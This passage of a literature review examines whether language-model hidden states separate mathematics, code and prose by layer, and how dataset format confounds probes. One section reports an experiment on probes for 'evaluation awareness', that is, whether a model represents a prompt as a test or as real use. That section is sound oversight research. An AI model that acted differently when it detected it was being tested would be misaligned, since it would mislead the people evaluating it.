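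By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that their fine-tuning hardly changed the pattern in LLaMA. This may be because mathematics, code and chat differ in vocabulary, so a base model already separates them to some degree. Sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection can use much the same words, so a model may need training on instructions before it represents them very differently.

### Code elements that lose their neighbourhoods

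Some groups become less compact with depth. In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) studied models that solve geometry problems by alternating written reasoning with Python code that draws a diagram. They used a parser to label elements of the code that Qwen3.5-9B wrote by broad category (control flow, function calls and data flow) and by the specific function called. At each layer, they trained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear support vector machine (a kind of linear probe) on the hidden states of these elements.

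In the deeper layers, nearest-neighbour accuracy declined for specific functions, and declined less for the broad categories. The linear probe remained more accurate for specific functions, because they were still separable along some directions even though their nearest neighbours now included other functions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model starts to group functions by what they do, so that several plotting functions overlap.

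If this is right, whether code separates at a late layer depends on how finely the researcher labels it. Code is an even broader label than function calls, so these results give no reason to expect code to become harder to tell apart from prose in later layers.

Accuracy barely changed across layers for a third set of labels, which recorded the mathematical symbols in each problem, such as fractions or angles. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict these labels from averaged vectors for the code. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0.66 at layers 10, 20 and 32 of the original model, and the linear probe scored 0.82, 0.81 and 0.83.

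They also report that reasoning steps and code steps separate in PCA plots across the layers. This is the closest their study comes to plotting mathematics against code, but they took the vectors from the marker that introduces each step. Code steps have a different marker from reasoning steps, so the markers alone could produce the separation. They find that the states within each kind of step spread out with depth, but they measure this with straight-line distances. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, hidden states grow longer through most of the layers, and the same growth here would increase those distances even if the directions of the vectors did not change.

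### Answers, traits and web topics

The change can also be abrupt. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) labelled multiple-choice questions by their correct answer and found a sudden transition between two neighbouring layers in all five models it tested. Just before the transition, the silhouette score in the full space was between −0.02 and 0.04, so the answers were hardly separated. At the next layer, both the score and the accuracy of reading the answer from the hidden states rose substantially. A figure with only an early, a middle and a late panel could show the result of such a jump but not how suddenly it happened.

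Studies that use other labels report further patterns. In UMAP plots by Harada and Hamada, personality traits were clearest in the shallower layers. *Embracing Anisotropy* reports clusters by school subject at layers 2, 8 and 19 alike.

Two studies of mixture-of-experts models suggest that differences between domains grow with depth. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *EMO* (2026) compared the experts used for web pages from different domains and found that the choice of experts reflected the domain only slightly in early layers and more clearly in later ones. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found that the same experts mattered for arithmetic, language and factual tasks in layers 0 to 5, but that this overlap dropped sharply in later layers. Both studies examined experts rather than hidden states. Two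 texts could use different experts and still have similar hidden states, so these results only indirectly support a growing separation in a plot of hidden states.

The table brings the results together.

| Label | Study | Model | Where separation was greatest | Measured or only seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and chat | Dong and colleagues | LLaMA | Layers 15 and 31 of the three plotted | Seen |
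| Language of the same problem | Shao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | First and last layers | Clusters seen, similarity measured |
| Type of task | Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | Later layers, growing from layers 10 to 15 | Seen |
| Specific function in code | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Earlier layers, judged by neighbours | Measured |
| Symbols in a mathematics problem | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | No clear change | Measured |
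| Correct answer | *Isotropy Cliffs* | Five models | After one abrupt transition | Measured |
| Personality trait | Harada and Hamada | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Shallower layers | Seen, and scored only on the plot |
| Domain of a web page | *EMO* | Mixture-of-experts models | Later layers | Measured on choice of experts |

### Word identity, context and the next token

A common explanation for these patterns is that a hidden state represents different things at different depths. Near the input, it mostly reflects the token at its position. In the middle layers, it reflects what that token means in context. Near the output, it reflects the token likely to come next.

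Rizwan and colleagues tested the first part directly by training a probe at each layer to identify the input token from the hidden state at its position. The token was easy to identify in the earliest layers and hardest in roughly the middle half of the model. It became somewhat easier to identify again in the later layers, before accuracy fell near the output. Word identity therefore fades, but not steadily from layer to layer.

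Hidden states shift towards the next token in the late layers because the model computes the scores for that token directly from the final hidden state. Two texts on unrelated subjects can therefore have similar final states if the same tokens are likely to follow them, and texts on the same subject may have very different ones. For example, a chat model might begin its replies to a geometry question and a cooking question with the same word, which could bring the last-token states of the two questions closer together in the late layers.

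This account explains the language results well. The language of a problem shows up early because it is obvious from the words, and again at the end because the reply will normally be in the same language. In the middle, the model can work on the problem in a way that depends less on language. The account also fits the results for answers in *Isotropy Cliffs*, because the model cannot represent an answer until it has worked it out.

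The personality traits fit this pattern less well. In Harada and Hamada's UMAP plots, the late layers separated the traits less clearly than earlier layers did. This is unexpected because the prompt told the model to output only the name of the trait, so the next token should depend on the trait. The model may have been unsure of the answers, or UMAP may have hidden groups that were still there, as the success of their linear probes suggests.

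Studies also disagree about which layers bring in context. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proposes that tokens exchange information broadly in the early layers, that the middle layers do more of their computation with limited exchange between tokens, and that the late layers refine the result selectively. If so, tokens may already have much of their context before they reach the middle layers.

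Shao and colleagues tried to test whether the middle layers do the reasoning. They stored the weights of one group of layers at lower precision and measured the loss of accuracy, then lowered the precision of all the other layers instead. By their combined score, the most important layers for GSM8K were the first two in Llama and the middle ones in Qwen2. The differences between groups were only a few percentage points, often close to the variation between runs. These results don't establish that mathematical reasoning happens in the same layers in every model.

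The boundaries between stages also depend on the measurement. Shao and colleagues put the start of Llama's output stage about two layers from the end, where neighbouring layers stop being almost identical. But in their results for the logic puzzles, the similarity between Chinese and English had already fallen from 0.81 at the 24th layer to 0.68 at the 28th.

### Prompt entropy and the compressed middle

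Skean and colleagues offer a more mathematical account, in which the middle layers are useful because they compress the input. Their main measure, prompt entropy, describes how widely the hidden states of a single text's tokens are spread out.

For a text of $T$ tokens, let $Z$ be the table with one row per token at a given layer. The matrix $ZZ^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Dividing it by its trace, the sum of its diagonal, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$ add up to one. Each eigenvalue is the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along one direction. Prompt entropy is then

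$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mu_i \log \mu_i$$

Skean and colleagues normally use this version, which is one of a family of entropies that differ in how they weight large and small eigenvalues. If all tokens point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If 100 tokens of equal length point in 100 perpendicular directions, every eigenvalue is 0.01 and the entropy is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of directions, which is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

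Skean and colleagues calculated prompt entropy on Wikipedia text. In Pythia, a family of left-to-right transformers, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again in later ones. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training, while the earliest layers settled quickly. In BERT, which reads in both directions, entropy stayed high across all layers. An image model trained to predict the next patch had a similar dip, but several other image models did not. The researchers conclude that the dip comes from training a model to predict what comes next.

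On their 32 embedding tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and it was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives scores for three models. The best layer averaged 53.3%, compared with 49.8% for the last layer, in Pythia 410M, 50.9% compared with 46.9% in Mamba 130M, and 66.8% compared with 64.7% in an 8-billion-parameter model adapted for embeddings. These comparisons slightly favour the intermediate layers, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same scores.

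The two findings are compatible, but compression may not be the reason the middle layers do well. Mamba, which is not a transformer, has a much flatter entropy curve than Pythia, but Mamba's intermediate layers also beat its last layer on all 32 tasks. An overspecialised last layer could explain this without any compression in the middle layers.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* attributes the dip to a different cause, the oversized hidden state at the first token. The two appeared together in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The paper proves that one very large vector is enough to lower the entropy, and its experiments on removing such vectors support this.

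This effect can be strong. If the first of the 100 perpendicular tokens in the earlier example becomes 100 times as long as the others, its eigenvalue rises to $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or about 0.99, and the other 99 eigenvalues add up to about 0.01. The entropy falls from 4.6 to 0.10, and the effective number of directions from 100 to 1.1, even though the other 99 tokens have not changed.

This matters for domain plots because prompt entropy measures how spread out the tokens are within one text, whereas a domain plot shows how texts differ from one another. A last-token plot leaves out the oversized first token, so it may not show the dip. Skean and colleagues define a separate measure, dataset entropy, which uses the average vectors of many texts and is closer to what a mean-pooled plot shows.

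Texts from a single source can also differ in how much the model compresses them. In the 2024 version, prompts from a medical chatbot dataset fell into two groups in the transformers' middle layers, one with higher entropy and one with lower. Skean and colleagues checked prompt length, complexity and overlap with the training data, but none explained the split.

### Word overlap in the middle layers

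Rizwan and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that the most compressed layers have the best representations. Part of their evidence comes from the sentences, paraphrases and decoys described earlier. In one example, the original sentence has a motorcycle parked inside a building, the paraphrase says that the building contains the parked motorcycle, and the decoy moves the motorcycle outside. The model passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the decoy. With random distances, it would pass a third of the time.

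The models included versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. With averaged vectors, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while with last-token states it tended to stall or improve slowly over those layers. The models separated paraphrases from decoys more reliably only in the later layers, after entropy had started to rise. Even in those layers, they often failed on the harder of the two test sets.

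The dip in task performance mentioned earlier, at 40% to 60% of the depth, covers the same range. It affected classification, retrieval and judging how similar two sentences are, and token identity was also hardest to recover there. The middle layers had therefore lost some information about the words without yet representing the meaning clearly. Rizwan and colleagues place the strongest representations in the later part of the model, often in the last few layers but not always in the very last.

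A similar weak region appeared in an embedding model whose entropy stayed roughly constant with depth. This suggests that compression does not cause the weakness. Mamba's results similarly suggest that intermediate layers can be good without compression.

The two groups agree that the last layer is often not the best one, but they disagree about the middle layers, possibly in part because they used different models and tasks. Skean and colleagues studied Pythia 410M in the most detail, whereas Rizwan and colleagues used newer models with several billion parameters.

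The later study found an exception in clustering tasks, which require grouping texts without labels. Scores on these tasks generally improved with depth, though unevenly, with no dip in the middle layers. This is the most relevant result for domain plots, because a plot that shows domains as clusters resembles these tasks more than it resembles the paraphrase test.

### What each account predicts for mathematics, code and general text

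If hidden states represent first the word itself, then its context, and then the next token, averaged vectors should separate the three domains from the start, because their vocabularies differ. In the middle layers, subject should matter more than wording. A plain-English request for a sorting function should move closer to sorting code, and a word problem about apples should move closer to algebra. In the late layers, texts should group by what is likely to follow them. The request for a function might then move back towards other requests if the model starts all its replies in a similar way.

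Skean and colleagues' account suggests that texts on different subjects should be easiest to separate near the middle layers, where performance on their embedding tasks often peaked. But their theory also implies that texts become harder to tell apart if the model compresses the tokens of each one too far. Compression could therefore make domains easier to separate by removing irrelevant detail, or harder by removing the differences between them.

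According to Rizwan and colleagues, wording still strongly influences representations near the middle layers, and later layers separate texts better by meaning. An ordinary plot of texts by domain would not show this, because texts from the same domain also tend to share wording. Python files, for example, share keywords that news articles lack, so the two groups should stay apart at every layer. Testing the account requires texts from different domains with similar wording. A word problem and a short story with the same people, objects and numbers should lie close together in the middle layers and move apart later.

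Based on the studies of task types and experts, separation should increase more steadily with depth. In an instruction-tuned model, it should increase most for the kinds of task the model was trained on.

Researchers have tested several of these ideas with other labels, but none of the studies in the table measured the distances between mathematics, code and general text at every layer in the full representation space. Dong and colleagues showed three layers of one model but gave no measurements. Zhao and colleagues had no code in their training data and included mathematics only among the held-out tasks.

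*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* gives only an indirect hint, because it measures tree-like structure within single prompts. In the middle layers, the median measurement was almost the same across domains, at 0.995 to 0.996. At the final layer, it ranged from 0.549 for a set of mathematics problems to 0.676 for the programming problems in HumanEval. This fits the idea that domains differ more near the output, but the measure may instead be too close to its maximum in the middle layers to show differences there.

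A researcher could test this directly with existing methods, by saving hidden states at every layer for texts from the three domains and computing a full-space silhouette score for one pair of domains at a time. Marques and colleagues recommend pairs because, when three domains are scored together, two that lie close to each other lower each other's scores and make the third look unusually distinct. Including English requests for code alongside the code itself would help to distinguish the accounts, which differ on what texts those requests should resemble at each layer.

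## Does the separation come from subject matter or from the way the datasets are written?

Mathematics, code and general text usually come from separate datasets, as in the plots by Dong and colleagues, so vocabulary, punctuation, length and phrasing change along with the subject. Any of these confounds could separate the groups even if the model represented nothing about subject matter. Measuring the distance between the groups at every layer would therefore not explain what separates them.

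### How recognisable a single dataset is

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) fine-tuned a small language model with 160 million parameters to identify which dataset a text came from. With six sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia and two general web collections, it was right 98.25% of the time, which is unsurprising because people can also tell code from an encyclopaedia.

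More worryingly, the classifier could also tell similar datasets apart. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all contain general web pages from the same web archive, with similar filters and a similar mix of topics. The classifier identified which of the three a text came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 87% of the time, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%.

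To find out what gave the source away, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts and trained new classifiers on them.

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence by another model | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Line breaks, lists and other formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

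Formatting made the largest difference, but no single feature explained everything. Two samples of "general text", or a mathematics dataset and a code dataset, can therefore differ systematically even when their subjects are similar.

The classifier was trained on about 160 million tokens per dataset, far more data than a probe trained on a few hundred hidden states, so C4 and FineWeb might well overlap in a plot. A researcher can test how much the choice of dataset matters by plotting two datasets from the same domain. If they lie nearly as far apart as mathematics and code do, the gap between domains is weak evidence that subject matter causes the separation.

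### Three reasoning benchmarks and a perfect probe

A confound can produce very convincing results. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with one kind of reasoning:

- **LogiQA 2.0** has logic questions about a short passage, labelled deductive.
- **ARC-Challenge** has science questions, labelled inductive.
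- **αNLI** asks which of two hypotheses better explains two observations, labelled abductive.

They put all 750 questions in the same prompt template, ran them through Qwen3-14B and saved the last-token state at each of its 40 layers. They then trained a linear probe to predict the kind of reasoning from these states. Its accuracy on held-out questions was near chance in the early layers, improved with depth and reached 100% at layer 32. UMAP showed three cleanly separated clusters at that layer. A permutation test, which compares the probe's accuracy with the accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, gave p < 0.0002.

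These results don't establish that the model represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. Predicting the type of reasoning was therefore the same task as predicting the source benchmark, so a probe trained to predict the benchmark also reached 100%.

Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

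They also tested whether the number of answer options explained the separation. αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, but the probe remained nearly perfect when they dropped αNLI, so the number of options was not essential. A probe given only that number scored 33.3%, which they treat as a sign that the number partly separates the groups. This is odd, because 33.3% is no better than guessing, and a classifier that labelled every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive would be right two thirds of the time.

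### Why removing the source also removes the label

The drop to chance follows almost automatically from including the source in the regression. Leaving aside the other two features and the slight shrinkage in ridge regression, the best prediction of a hidden state from its source is the average for that source. The part left over for text $i$ is then

$$r_i = h_i - \bar h_{s(i)}$$

where $s(i)$ is the text's source and $\bar h_{s(i)}$ is the average hidden state for that source. Within each source, these remainders average to zero. Because each source has one reasoning label, the averages for deductive, inductive and abductive questions are all zero too. When three equally large groups have the same average, the best weights for a logistic-regression probe on that data are zero, and it can only guess.

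This would happen whatever caused the original difference. For example, one column of the hidden state might represent deductive reasoning, with a value of 10 for every LogiQA question and 0 for the rest. Subtracting each dataset's average would set that column to 0 everywhere, and the probe would fail just as it did here.

The subtraction removes subject matter as well as format. ARC is about science and αNLI is about everyday events, so the source label also covers topic, vocabulary and difficulty. Removing response length is also questionable, because the model produces the response after reading the prompt. If deduction takes more steps than other kinds of reasoning, length is partly a result of the reasoning.

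Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may also remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work remove only the option count and response length. Their experiment shows that probes on these three datasets can't distinguish reasoning from format, which undermines any claim that the clusters represent kinds of reasoning. It doesn't show that format explains all of the separation.

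The paper also attributes other geometric differences to format. The states effectively varied in about 21 directions for the deductive questions, 29 for the inductive ones and 34 for the abductive ones. The regression does not test this claim, because subtracting the same vector from every point in a group leaves the distances within the group unchanged, so these differences would largely remain after the regression.

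### The steering test and the written reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the separation affects the model's answers. At layer 32, they added a vector pointing from the average hidden state of one reasoning type toward that of another. For comparison, they added vectors of the same length in 20 random directions. They used up to 15 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly.

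Steering along the chosen direction corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for the random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286$$

This result is no evidence that the direction has a special effect, and it is only weak evidence that it has none. With 15 questions, 40% means six corrected answers, and 31.7% means between four and five. Even if the chosen direction had beaten all 20 random ones, the p-value would have been 1/21, or about 0.048.

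Correcting wrong answers is also an indirect test of whether a direction controls the kind of reasoning, because a model could switch from deduction to induction and still get the question wrong. Random vectors corrected nearly a third of the answers, so much of the improvement probably came from disturbing the model enough to change its answer. The paper does report that the model changed its reasoning type at a comparable rate under both kinds of steering.

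Another test compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Sahoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But with 750 questions, the standard error is under 2 percentage points, so the match is weak but clearly better than chance. It could come from real differences in reasoning or from words that the questions share with the descriptions.

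### Arithmetic and language in separate regions

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) come closer to comparing mathematics with general text in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*. Prompted by findings from neuroscience that language and other kinds of thinking activate different parts of the brain, they asked whether language models also keep the two apart. They used four main sets of texts.

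| Texts | Number | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text in five languages | 500 | A question about how someone sees the world | Language |
| Questions with a number as the answer | 200 | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | Language |
| Equations | 100 | `3*1-2=?` | Arithmetic |
| Equations in words | 200 | three times one minus two equals? | Arithmetic |

They trained linear probes on last-token states from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main results are for Gemma. The probe distinguished language from arithmetic with 100% accuracy in every layer except the embedding layer. The generalised discrimination value, the distance-based score described earlier, was negative for most pairs of datasets at most layers, which also indicates separation.

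The number questions and the spelled-out equations are good controls. The spelled-out equations contain no digits, so digits alone don't account for the split. The number questions show that expecting a number as the answer doesn't account for it either.

But the probe also separated sets within each group with 100% accuracy, distinguishing general text from number questions and equations in digits from equations in words. An equation and its spelled-out version have the same mathematical content, so the model's states must reflect how a text is written at least as reliably as what it is about. The prompt is a likely cause of the separation between general text and number questions, since every set except general text began with an instruction to answer with numbers alone. This instruction can't explain the main split, because the number questions had it too and were in the language group.

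### What failure at the embedding layer shows

For last-token states, the probe's failure at the embedding layer doesn't rule out different tokens as the only cause of the separation, although Kisako and colleagues argue that it does. They deliberately ended most of their texts with the same question mark, so most of the vectors at the embedding layer were identical, as explained earlier for prompts with a shared ending. The probe would have failed there however different the rest of the texts were.

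At the next layer, attention can bring in the earlier tokens. Equations written in words repeat "plus", "minus", "times", "equals" and a few small numbers, so a simple word count could probably identify them perfectly. If the probe relied on vocabulary, we would therefore expect perfect accuracy from the first layer on. A better test would average the embeddings of all the tokens in each text, or train a classifier on word counts, and check how well either method separates the groups.

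In another experiment, they shuffled the word order of the general texts, which destroys the grammar but keeps the same words. The shuffled and original texts lay close together, and both were far from arithmetic. This suggests that the distance between language and arithmetic depends mostly on the words. But the shuffled and original texts gradually moved apart through the layers, so later layers also reflected something that word counts can't capture.

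The results for word problems are the most relevant to domain plots. Kisako and colleagues applied their probe, trained on language and arithmetic, to GSM8K. It classified the problems as language at every layer, although solving them takes arithmetic. It did the same with hybrid items that describe a number in words and then subtract from it, such as "{the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=?". Both sets also formed their own clusters.

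Kisako and colleagues suggest that a model may have many arithmetic regions, one for each task format. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to recognise equations, since it could assign only two labels and word problems look more like prose than like equations. Either way, the position of "mathematics" relative to general text could be quite different in a plot that uses GSM8K than in one that uses bare equations.

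### Word identity in early layers

The arithmetic probe was perfect from the first layer, while the reasoning probe of Sahoo and colleagues was near chance in the early layers. This may be because of how the texts are written. Equations share few tokens with ordinary prose, but the three reasoning benchmarks are all in English and were presented with the same instructions, so a smaller part of each prompt differs between them.

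When groups separate in early layers, individual tokens may be the cause. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared true and false answers in three models and four datasets. For each layer, Aiersilan divided the distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups. In half of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, this ratio was highest at layer 0, where the last-token state is only the embedding of the answer's final token and so can't represent whether the whole answer is true. The groups overlapped heavily in the PCA and t-SNE plots at those layers, while linear probes on the natural-language datasets did best in the middle or later layers.

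A researcher who chose a layer by this ratio would have picked the layer with the least information about truth. Differences in final punctuation could make a domain plot misleading in the same way.

Word identity can also make comparisons of probe accuracy between layers misleading. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at the first layer (97.2%) than at the second (96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents grammar better.

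To check, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a new probe to predict it. A probe can only succeed at this **control task** by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. It was 26.0 points at the first layer and 31.4 at the second, so the first layer's small advantage may exist only because words are easier to identify there. Similarly, domains may be easier for a probe to tell apart in early layers because it can still pick out words such as "import" or "theorem".

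*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe used a model with random weights. The score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

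### Reasoning against recall

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows that matching texts by length does not remove differences in vocabulary. The study compared reasoning problems with factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. At first, the reasoning problems were competition-style problems from MATH-500, and the factual questions came from PopQA. A classifier given only the length of each prompt told the two sets apart with about 96.5% accuracy.

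Pairing problems and questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then added GSM8K and TriviaQA and matched the two groups by their overall distribution of lengths, yielding 400 examples. Length alone now predicted the group 64.75% of the time, so matching had removed most but not all of the length confound.

A classifier using the hidden states reached 99.75% accuracy at the best layers, but one using only word frequencies in the prompt reached 96.0%. On 400 examples, these accuracies correspond to 1 error and 16 errors. Nabi therefore describes the result as a separation of these two groups of tasks and does not claim to have found a general direction for reasoning.

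Nabi found two directions that each separated the groups as well as a probe on all 1,024 dimensions. One ran between the group averages, and the other came from the probe's weights. The paper takes this as evidence against the idea that length, topic and format are encoded along several separate directions. But several causes can add up to one direction. Suppose length moves the average by 1 unit along one axis, vocabulary by 2 along another and subject by 2 along a third. The difference between the group averages is then

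$$d = (1, 2, 2), \qquad \|d\| = \sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$$

Projecting the texts onto $d$ separates the groups by 3 units, more than any of the three causes does alone. A single direction can separate the groups perfectly even though it mixes all three causes. The full probe could hardly do better, because accuracy was already near its maximum.

In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions fell to around 0.75 near layer 15, an angle of about 40 degrees, yet each direction classified almost perfectly. Nabi also examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. The separating directions in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45, but the groups remained just as easy to tell apart. Finding a direction that classifies well therefore does not identify the direction the model uses, if it uses one. This also limits what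 the steering test by Sahoo and colleagues can show, since it tried only the direction between group averages.

### Baselines from word counts and untrained models

A baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy can be achieved without the model. The most common baseline is a classifier trained on TF-IDF features, which count the words in each text and give less weight to words that appear in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only to the extent that it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common label. It reports the gap between the probe and the stronger baseline.

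The gap varies widely. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used hidden states to classify descriptions by emotion, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested several concepts, including sentiment.

| Label | Chance | Word counts | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or recall (Nabi) | 50% | 96.0% | 99.75% |
| Ten emotions (*From Encoding to Generation*) | 10% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Sentiment, AUROC (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

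In the emotion study, a probe on the initial token embeddings reached 54.5%, almost the same as word counts. The score rose by about nine points by the eleventh layer. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* attributes the improvement to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning a word count misses. On toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, word counts alone scored between 0.90 and 0.98.

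Labels that sound abstract can also be easy to guess from vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions by level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. A classifier based on word counts identified the correct level 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

Even so, hidden states contain more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict what a request would require of a model. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B beat predictions based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. In the study of reasoning operations discussed earlier, Jeong and colleagues also found that hidden states did better overall than the best text-only classifier in all three of their models. The text-only classifier did slightly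 better on only one operation, breaking a problem into parts, because it could rely on stock phrases.

A probe on hidden states could beat word counts by detecting formatting, which word counts miss, so a higher score doesn't prove that the probe has found subject matter. On the original C4 and FineWeb texts, the full classifier beat word counts by 24 points, but much of its advantage disappeared when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks and lists.

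A classifier based on word counts would probably separate ordinary samples of mathematics, code and prose with close to 100% accuracy. No probe could do much better, so the comparison would be uninformative. The word-count baseline becomes useful once the texts are similar enough for it to make mistakes.

Another check is to run the same analysis on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through an untrained BERT, and a simple probe on the averaged hidden states still predicted sentiment better than chance. The title refers to a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using a common analysis of the time, found apparent responses to social scenes.

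This happens because random layers scramble word information without destroying all of it. In Hewitt and Liang's study, an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% on the word-labelling task, almost as good as the trained layers. But its selectivity was only 20.6 points, which suggests the probe relied more on recognising words.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses two versions of the randomised baseline. The first randomises every weight, which shows what the text and architecture provide without training. The second keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything else, so comparing it with the trained model shows what the trained layers add to the embeddings. The second version is more useful for testing a claim that domains separate with depth.

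Shuffling the labels is a much weaker check. Accuracy with shuffled labels was 10.6% in the emotion study and 48.75% in Nabi's, both about chance. That rules out some errors in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it doesn't rule out confounds. Nabi's experiment passed this check even though word counts could predict the real labels 96% of the time.

In their control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label. A better control for domains would do the same with whole datasets. With two datasets each of mathematics, code and prose, a researcher could form three arbitrary pairs, such as one mathematics set with one code set, and train a probe to predict which pair a text comes from. If this probe does as well as one trained on the real domains, high accuracy only shows that the datasets are recognisable.

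### An experiment that crosses format with purpose

The most direct way to deal with a confound is to vary it separately from the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as real use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which also differ in format.

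The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two of the datasets that Dong and colleagues plotted. The benchmark questions came from GSM8K and two multiple-choice benchmarks, and the chat messages came from ShareGPT. Devbunova matched the two groups by length, then added two more sets. One was ShareGPT messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The other was opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, which served as test material in a conversational format.

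The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as a test at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a test | Chat messages | Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. It misclassified almost all of both new sets, with the same pattern at the other layers tested. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without a benchmark template, had almost no effect, so layout mattered more than language style.

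The probe trained on all four sets did much better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as recovering a genuine signal about context, which goes further than the evidence. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can normally divide four tight clusters into any two pairs. Since the test prompts came from the same four sets, the probe could have done well by learning to recognise each set individually. Testing it on a fifth source would show whether it had learned anything more general.

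Some rewritten prompts contained answers that the rewriting model had added by mistake. The standard probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these, and about 94% afterwards.

### A design for mathematics, code and prose

The same approach could separate subject from form in a domain plot. A researcher would write each problem as prose, as a formula and as a program, and include problems that aren't mathematical.

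| Form | Arithmetic | Keeping track of an object |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | One robe needs 2 bolts of blue cloth and half as much white. How many bolts is that? | Ana gives box 2 to Ben, and Ben gives it to Carl. Who has box 2? |
| Formula | 2 + 2/2 = ? | Box 2: Ana → Ben → Carl = ? |
| Program | `blue = 2; white = blue / 2; print(blue + white)` | `box2 = "Ana"; box2 = "Ben"; box2 = "Carl"; print(box2)` |

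If the points in a plot group by column, the layer separates the two subjects. If they group by row, it separates the forms. Both can happen at once, so a measurement in the full space is more informative. For each form $f$, the researcher subtracts one subject's average from the other's:

$$\delta_f = \bar h_{\text{arithmetic},\,f} - \bar h_{\text{tracking},\,f}$$

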